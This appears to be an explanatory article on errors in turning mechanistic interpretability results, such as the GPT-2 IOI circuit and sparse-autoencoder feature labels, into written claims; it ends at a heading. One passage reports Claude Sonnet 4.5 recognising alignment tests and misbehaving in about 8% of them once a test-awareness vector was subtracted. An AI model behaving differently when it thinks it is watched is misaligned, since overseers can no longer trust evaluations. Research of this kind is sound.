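# Errors in Turning Interpretability Results into Written Claims

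## Interpretability artifacts and the sentences written about them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that studies how the internal computations of neural networks produce their outputs. Most of the networks studied are language models, the kind behind chatbots. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well. Because no programmer writes the model's rules, it comes without documentation, and researchers run experiments to learn how it works. These experiments produce artifacts, which are outputs that researchers can store and recheck, such as a table of interventions, a list of components or a fitted formula.

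A written claim is a sentence in a paper, report or label about what an artifact shows, such as "this head copies the name" or "the network does addition this way". The claim can be wrong even when the data are right, and most readers read the claim without opening the data.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide interpretability work into three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the description. They argue that a description is only a hypothesis until it passes validation, and that researchers commonly conflate hypotheses with conclusions.

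### What a language model contains

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. To compute these scores, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and changes that list layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Researchers call this list the residual stream. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a list of 768 numbers for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any layer is the sum of everything added so far.

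Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones. The weights sum to one, and a head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. One set of parameters determines how the head chooses where to attend, and another determines what it then adds to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The name "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

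The other main component is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. Its individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to describe, so many researchers work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers treat as representing something.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the list of feature strengths and $D(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training minimises

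$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training gives each feature an index number but no meaning. A person, or more often another language model, then reads texts on which the feature is strongly active and writes a feature label, which is a short description of what the feature responds to.

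### How researchers test a component

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find one, because observing activations shows only correlations.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crude way is to set its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a typical non-zero value, so they used the component's average output instead.

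Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts, one asking for the capital of France and one for the capital of Italy. If an activation from the Italy prompt moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, the component matters to the difference between the prompts. The experiment does not show which components handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Path patching is a narrower variant in which the replacement reaches only one chosen destination.

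A faithfulness score measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit preserves when researchers ablate the rest of the model. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of finishing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one.

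Over 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference was 3.56, and the correct name outscored the repeated name 99.3% of the time. That percentage compares only two names, so it would be a mistake to report it as the model's accuracy on IOI. Because other words also compete, the model's mean probability for the correct name was only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) had the model generate its own continuations and found exact matches on 79.7% of 300 prompts.

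The published circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues match it to a three-step procedure: find all the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the remaining name.

| Group | Heads | Role in the published account |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
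| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the prompt, turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
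| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the Name Movers |

The names are not all settled: *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), for one, lists 10.7 as a copy-suppression head.

Wang and colleagues also altered the information that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on and fitted a formula to the resulting logit difference. The formula is approximately $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. $S_{pos}$ is 1 when the information about the position of the first "John" is intact and −1 when it is inverted. $S_{tok}$ is defined the same way for the identity of the name, with 0 for a random name. Position therefore affects the logit difference more than twice as much as identity does.

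Ablating everything outside the 26 heads reduced the logit difference by 0.46, or 13%, which gives a faithfulness score of 87%, though this figure depends on the ablation method. A high score does not show that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checking whether the two still agreed. The two agreed when random sets or whole groups of heads were removed, but a search for the worst case found sets where they differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56.

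Even the size of the circuit depends on the question. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. A set qualified if replacing its activations with ones from a different prompt made the output follow that prompt more than 90% of the time. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small, and two were enough in five models with the same architecture but other random seeds. The 26-head and three-head circuits are both sound results, and "the IOI circuit" could refer to either.

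### From a measurement to an abstract

The Name Mover Heads are a good example for tracing a result from data to written claim, because Wang and colleagues report every stage.

The starting point is a path-patching experiment by Wang and colleagues. For each head, they took a normal prompt and replaced that head's activation with the one from a matching prompt with three unrelated names. The replacement could affect the output directly but not through other heads. They recorded the change in logit difference on more than 200 prompt pairs. The raw artifact is a table with a number for every head on every pair.

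Averaging over the pairs reduced the table to one number per head. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 stood out because each caused a large drop. Averaging also removed the variation between prompts, so a head that always helps a little can have the same average as one that helps a lot on only some templates.

The three heads' average attention to the correct name was 0.59, so about two fifths of their attention went elsewhere. Their copy score was above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To calculate the copy score, Wang and colleagues simulated what a head would add if it attended only to a single name, then counted how often that name was among the five highest logits.

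The name "Name Mover Heads" leaves out the 0.59, the simulation and the top five, and it suggests that these heads specialise in names. But the paper's appendix reports that most of the regular, Backup and Negative Name Movers also affected next-token prediction on repeated sequences of random tokens. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the heads do work beyond IOI.

The paragraph that introduces the group describes the heads by their role in an algorithm, where they "output the remaining name" and "copy the names they attend to". A reader could fairly infer that the model would fail without these three heads. But when Wang and colleagues knocked them out, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the Backup heads compensated. The paragraph is a fair description of the intact model, but it doesn't support the inference, and the result that contradicts the inference appears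 several pages later.

The abstract of "Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't discuss individual heads. It presents "an explanation for how GPT-2 small performs a natural language task", with 26 heads in seven classes. It omits that the study used 15 templates and that the explanation covers only attention heads, since the circuit experiments left the MLP blocks alone. In a separate check, ablating all the MLP blocks except the first pushed the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The abstract does acknowledge that the tests "point to remaining gaps in our understanding".

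Later descriptions change the wording again. The ICLR conference's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* has another version of the abstract, which mentions 28 heads and a task "that requires logical reasoning". In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Nanda presents IOI as "the task of understanding" that the sentence should end in "Mary". The central measurement in the experiments compares the scores of two names, and none of the experiments measured reasoning or understanding.

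Language models now also restate the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments to run. The model listed most of the groups of heads correctly, but its Duplicate Token Heads included 1.4, which is not in the published circuit, and 2.2, which is a Previous Token Head.

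### Bad artifacts and bad sentences

An artifact is bad when the experiment itself is wrong, for example because a bug patched the wrong token or an average came from unsuitable prompts. Careful wording cannot fix a bad artifact. If the experiment is fine but someone has misdescribed it, rewriting the sentence is often enough, and there is no need to discard the artifact.

The IOI circuit looks like a largely sound artifact. Haklay and colleagues tested the published groups by swapping parameters between pairs of heads, since two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They scored each grouping on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that heads resemble their own group more than the others. The published groups scored 0.21, which is loose clustering but far better than the −0.28 for random groups. The account also predicted the effect of a change to the prompts: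 if the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the correct name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi documented a bad claim that they had written themselves about good data. They ran an SAE with 24,576 features on their 300 IOI prompts and looked for features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed. The top feature, 17,491, had a mean activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its public label concerned cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, compared with 19 of the other 255. They therefore wrote the obvious interpretation,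 that the word "keys" activates a cryptography concept, which interferes with the IOI computation.

They then tested the explanation by ablating the feature, which should have restored the right answers. Instead, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. When they regenerated the prompts with five random seeds, the failures on "the keys" persisted, at rates of 75.0% to 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one run. The activations were correct throughout, but the explanation had to be dropped.

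*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction. It compares the causal strength of published claims with the strength of the evidence behind them and finds a gap. The paper warns against citing this gap as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, and attributes it to a vocabulary that does not yet reflect the strength of causal evidence.

### Mislabeling, overreach and misattribution

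Bad sentences about sound artifacts go wrong in three main ways.

Mislabeling is giving an artifact a name or description that does not match what it does. An IOI example would be "Head 11.2 is a spare copier of the correct name." The head belongs to the Backup Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues found that it attends more to "John", the wrong name, and favours it in the output.

Overreach is claiming more than the evidence supports, whether in causal strength, completeness or scope. "These 26 heads are the complete mechanism by which GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects" overreaches on completeness because of the MLP blocks and the worst-case sets, and on scope because the evidence comes from 15 templates.

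Misattribution is crediting a behaviour to the wrong component or the wrong algorithm. The claim "Feature 17,491 makes GPT-2 small name the wrong person" is an example, because the failures continued after Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the feature.

The errors can occur together, and fixing one may leave another in place. Suppose someone looks at more texts on which feature 17,491 is active and corrects its label from "cryptographic keys" to "the word *keys*". The new label fits the IOI prompts better, but the claim that the feature causes the model's failures is still wrong. Testing that claim requires intervening on the feature.

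## Working out what a sentence claims

It is often easier to tell what an experiment shows than what a sentence about it claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), seven language models graded the causal strength of 186 claims from 50 papers, using the same instructions. All seven gave the same grade to the method behind a claim in 69.9% of cases, but to the claim's wording in only 34.4%.

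Five questions help work out what a sentence claims before anyone checks it. An example sentence is "Head 9.6 is the mechanism that picks the indirect object", which someone might write about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

1. Which component is it about? "Head 9.6" is precise enough for another researcher to find the head and intervene on it. "The honesty feature" would not be, without the name of the SAE and the feature's index number.
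2. What function does it give the component? Here the verb is "picks", which credits 9.6, a copying head, with work that the S-Inhibition Heads do.
3. Is the claim correlational or causal? "Mechanism" is a causal word.
4. Which inputs and models does it cover? The sentence names none, so a reader may take it to cover English sentences in general. The evidence comes from 15 templates and one model.
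5. Does it claim "a" mechanism or "the" mechanism? "The" suggests that nothing else does the job, but the Backup Name Mover Heads can take over from 9.6.

The wording doesn't always settle these questions. "The circuit" can mean "the circuit that we found", as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a hedge, as in "Head 9.6 may be the mechanism", makes the claim less confident but doesn't change any of the five answers.

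### Three rungs of causal claims

The question about causation needs a more precise answer than yes or no. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder. The lowest rung, association, covers whether A and B tend to occur together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing A changes B. The highest, the counterfactual, covers whether B would have been different on a particular occasion if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

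Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. Let $h$ be the model's activations at one layer, and let $y$ record whether the model refuses.

At the association rung, researchers collect prompts, note which ones the model refuses, and check whether a layer's activations help to predict refusal, that is, whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. If they do, the researchers can write that refusal is decodable from that layer, meaning that an outside classifier can predict it from the activations. This result doesn't support the claim that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may hold some other concept, such as whether the prompt mentions a weapon, that affects both the activations and the refusal.

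At the intervention rung, researchers replace the activations with a chosen value $\tilde{h}$, let the rest of the model run, and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. The "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves. A difference supports the sentence "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions." It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because interventions elsewhere might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

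At the counterfactual rung, researchers take one prompt $x_0$ on which a jailbreak worked and ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse. In symbols, they look for activations $\tilde{h}$ such that $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ is a refusal. An answer supports a claim about that one run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, an account of how the variables in the system determine one another.

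Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A counterfactual question is whether it would have answered "Rome" if its layer-5 activations had been those it has on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions behind the observed run, change one variable, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, so most counterfactual sentences in the field are intervention results worded too strongly.

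This part of their argument is open to challenge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a neural network is a deterministic function, and researchers can repeat a run exactly and intervene at any point. If nothing about the run is hidden, patching the Eiffel Tower prompt and reading the output seems to answer the question about that prompt. But the counterfactual about a concept remains open. The patch doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had merely "placed the tower in Italy", because the layer-5 activations may carry much besides location. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open research question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. Papers also usually report patching results as averages over many prompts, and an average doesn't support a claim about any single one.

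A sentence's verb is a rough guide to its rung. In the instructions for their grading study, Joshi and colleagues put "correlates with", "predicts" and "activates on" at association; "mediates", "influences" and "is sufficient for" at intervention; and "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "stores" at the counterfactual rung. But the checklist at the end of the paper lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from", so a writer who uses the word should say which experiment it stands for.

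### When two explanations fit the same data

An experiment can be on the right rung and still not settle the question. Three terms from statistics and causal inference describe how this happens. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. For a patching experiment, it might be the average change in the output when one activation is replaced. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. An estimand is identifiable if all the hypotheses in a class give it the same value and different classes give it different values. Measuring it then shows which class contains the correct hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is correct.

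The logical operation XOR ("exclusive or") is a small example. It outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another is to check for "A without B" and "B without A", then output 1 if either check succeeds.

| A | B | At least one on | Both on | A without B | B without A | Output |
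|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms belong to the same equivalence class because someone who sees only their inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. The number of internal checks that succeed when both inputs are on is not identifiable from that evidence, because it is two for one algorithm and zero for the other.

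Looking inside the network may not settle the matter, even though the intermediate values differ. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and on average they could read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in 535.8 different ways.

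Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had perfect matches in the same network, 159 in total.

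These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons counts as two incompatible explanations. But if two algorithms pass the same causal test, the test doesn't identify a single algorithm. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out an explanation either. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

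How far this carries over to language models is uncertain. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, at least up to four gates, and a language model must learn far more than four tasks. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

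The example also shows a limit of faithfulness scores, which compare outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement between outputs behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the model's activations layer by layer. Both XOR algorithms have perfect behavioural faithfulness, so a sentence about *how* the network computes XOR needs evidence about the steps. In the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, even a test of the steps left two candidates.

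A good score singles out one causal explanation only if certain conditions, called identification assumptions, hold. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behaviour in question. A large patching effect does not confirm any of these, since the effect could have travelled through the dormant pathway. Papers rarely state such assumptions.

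### What three common methods support

Joshi and colleagues compare what researchers usually want to claim from three common methods with what the evidence shows.

| Method | Usual claim | What the evidence supports | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own unique set of concepts | The features rebuild the training activations well while few are active at once (association) | Evidence that no other set would do as well |
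| Automatic feature labels | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text (association) | Evidence of what the feature does in the model |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention) | Evidence that no other circuit would have the same effect |

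Experiments have shown the gap for SAEs. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Lin and Liu describe, compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one, which is evidence against the idea that either had found the model's own list of concepts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi encountered the gap for labels with feature 17,491.

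Joshi and colleagues place all three of the usual claims on the counterfactual rung, which blurs a distinction they draw elsewhere in the paper. Uniqueness is a separate requirement from the rung. A researcher who goes from observing an SAE feature to ablating it has moved from association to intervention, but hasn't ruled out a different dictionary of features. It is safer to ask separately whether the experiment is on a high enough rung and whether it excludes rival explanations.

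### From causal effect to function

Neither check helps much with the verb. Two researchers may agree that a head affects the output but disagree about what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of neuroscience to propose principles that cover this gap.

Their starting point is that every result depends on how researchers measured it. They then separate five questions:

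- Is the neuron, feature, head or circuit the right unit for explaining the behaviour?
- Does the model use the information that researchers can decode from it?
- What does the component do, beyond having some effect?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across conditions and models?

The last answer may show that the original unit was the wrong one, in which case the inquiry starts again.

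Neuroscientists have faced the same problems. They can decode the category of an object a person sees from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden silencing disturbed circuits downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. Similarly, when researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects the response of the whole system.

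Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a component performs and to test a prediction that does not follow from a rival account. Suppose one person thinks head 9.6 copies whichever name it attends to, and another thinks it strengthens whichever name the earlier layers already favour. Both expect the logit difference to fall when the head is ablated. If someone forces the head to attend to "John" instead, only the first person expects a higher logit for "John". Wang and colleagues' copy score is evidence of this more specific kind.

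Finding out how components relate to each other requires separate experiments. When researchers briefly silenced the motor planning area in one hemisphere of mice preparing a movement, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, activity did not recover in time. Comparing the two results showed that each side could sustain the plan and restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

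The proposal rests on historical cases like these. Hu and colleagues don't test whether researchers who follow the principles make fewer mistakes.

### Three sentences rewritten

When a sentence claims more than its evidence supports, the writer can run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. Joshi and colleagues found that well-calibrated papers tend to describe what a method achieved, as in "probes fail to generalise" (probes are small classifiers trained on a model's activations), and to avoid verbs about what the model does internally.

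Suppose the evidence for the sentence "The model represents sentiment at layer 12" is a probe that sorts positive from negative texts with 92% accuracy. The sentence should then read, "A linear classifier trained on layer-12 activations predicts the sentiment of new texts with 92% accuracy." The original wording suggests that the model uses this information, which nobody has tested.

The sentence "Head 9.6 is the mechanism that picks the indirect object" is based on the path-patching experiment by Wang and colleagues. A version that matches this evidence is "On templated IOI prompts, head 9.6 contributes directly to GPT-2 small's preference for the correct name." This version names the model and the prompts, drops "the mechanism", and replaces "picks" with an effect that the researchers measured.

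Claims such as "The model has a refusal variable" often rest on steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations and observe how the behaviour changes. If refusals become more frequent, researchers could write, "Adding this vector to the activations makes the model refuse more of the tested prompts." The vector may mix several concepts or act through a mechanism the model does not normally use, and other vectors may work equally well. To argue for an internal variable, researchers would need to show at least that the effect extends to other kinds of prompts and that the vector changes little besides refusal.

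### Practical use or causal identification

Some researchers doubt that identification should be the standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal.

The team came to this view partly through its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity, but found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from trying to use the features. For example, it expected classifiers built on SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but found this was mostly false.

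Its main example of useful but partial understanding involves Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

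On this view, it matters little if several incompatible explanations fit, as long as researchers can use the chosen one to predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to their results, provided that researchers state their practical goal.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. Google DeepMind concedes the general risk and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". Such a detector would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

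Both sides cite the poor performance of SAE-based classifiers on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind takes it as evidence that trying a method on a task reveals more than internal metrics do. Joshi and colleagues say it should be expected when the training data do not determine which features will generalise. The practical side has the stronger case so far, because experiments on tasks exposed the failure and the causal framework explained it afterwards. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that testing the framework's predictions in advance remains future work.

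Much of the dispute is about which research to do and has less bearing on how to word the results. Lin and Liu limit their demands to papers that use causal vocabulary, which is their answer to the objection that interpretability is engineering. An engineer who writes "this monitor caught 90% of the test cases" does not need to identify a mechanism.

In the Sonnet 4.5 case, "With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of tests" reports the result of an intervention. "The tests had been hiding a misbehaviour rate of 8%" is a counterfactual claim about what the model would have done if it had not recognised the tests. That claim is true only if subtracting the vector removed the recognition and did nothing else to raise the rate. According to Google DeepMind, a core difficulty of such work is checking that a change in behaviour is not just a side effect of the intervention.

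## Writing and checking feature labels

A feature label such as "days of the week" is a claim of association, so it is correct if the feature is active on the texts the label covers and inactive on the rest. Many labels fail this test, and the scores researchers publish with them often don't show this.

### How researchers make and score labels

Most labelling follows a method introduced by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. The usual steps are:

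1. Run a large body of text through the model and record how active the feature is on each token.
2. Pick passages on which the feature is active, usually the strongest ones, and mark the active tokens.
3. Show the passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description and some other passages to a language model, the scorer, which has to predict the feature's activity. The label's score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

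Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features. They recorded activity over 10 million tokens and showed the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens per feature. For a feature that was active on phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Rare features cause trouble at the first step. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, which left nothing to label. (Some newer systems skip the passages and have a model describe activations directly.)

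Bills and colleagues scored their labels by simulation, in which the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper scores and compared them with human ratings of 81 labels. The costs below are for Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
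| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing catch different errors. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal texts, and its label is just "the word *the*". The label would score well on fuzzing, because the marked words in active passages match it, but badly on detection, because almost every passage contains "the".

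A good score on either test can mislead. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 passages where it was active and 100 where it was not, but active passages are much rarer in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its label lets the scorer classify 90% of each kind correctly. Out of 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would mark as active 90 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Fewer than 1% of the passages it marked would actually be active, despite a score of 0.9.

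Papers sometimes claim more than these scores support. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median label accuracy of 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, and infers that most of the labels "are faithful". If the feature is active on half the test passages, guessing scores 0.5, and a label that scores 0.75 is wrong on one passage in four. The scores support the weaker claim that the typical label predicted about three quarters of the test cases correctly.

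### Testing the best labels from 2023

In an announcement with the same title as the paper by Bills and colleagues, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the GPT-4 labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that they accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) counted about 1,700 labels in this top group, covering 0.6% of all the neurons, and tested 300 of them in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

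They looked for two kinds of error. To find texts that a label covered but that did not activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the label and put each one in a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand, and more than 95% were valid. To find texts that activated the neuron but fell outside the label, they searched a large corpus for passages that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

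Precision is the share of covered texts on which the neuron is active. Recall is the share of activating texts that the label covers. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried information. But the typical neuron was inactive on more than a third of the texts its label covered, and half of what activated it fell outside the label. The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and inactive on "Thursday" in another. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

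All 300 labels had original GPT-4 scores of at least 0.8, and the correlation between those scores and F1 was only −0.1. The GPT-4 score therefore didn't help identify which of these top labels were accurate. It may still separate terrible labels from decent ones, since correlations over a narrow range tend to be weak.

Huang and colleagues explain with an example how a wrong label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten passages: five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. The five strongest passages contain "2000" and fit the label. The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 0.1% of texts do, the chance of that is

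$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although its precision is 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of both years. A larger random sample is an inefficient remedy, since it would take about 3,000 texts to have a 95% chance of including "2001" even once. It is much easier to read the label and write a sentence with "2001" in it.

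Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the labels pointed to neurons that the model uses. For example, if the chosen neurons carry the year, copying their values from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. In similar tests on tasks such as unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random neurons. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better, but still far worse than neurons chosen simply because their activity correlated best with the relevant words.

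Intervening on a single neuron did not change an answer on any task, so such a failure is weak evidence against that neuron's label. The comparison between groups is more informative because it shows that some neurons did matter to the tasks and that the labels were little help in finding them.

These numbers describe GPT-4's labels for neurons and don't carry over to current labels. SAE features are easier to label, and Paulo and colleagues found that they scored significantly higher than neurons. But the sampling problem remains, because it comes from how researchers choose the test passages, not from the explainer's quality. A better explainer may also help less than expected. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to human-written labels.

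Some labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Another, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't make clear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better than English.

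### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

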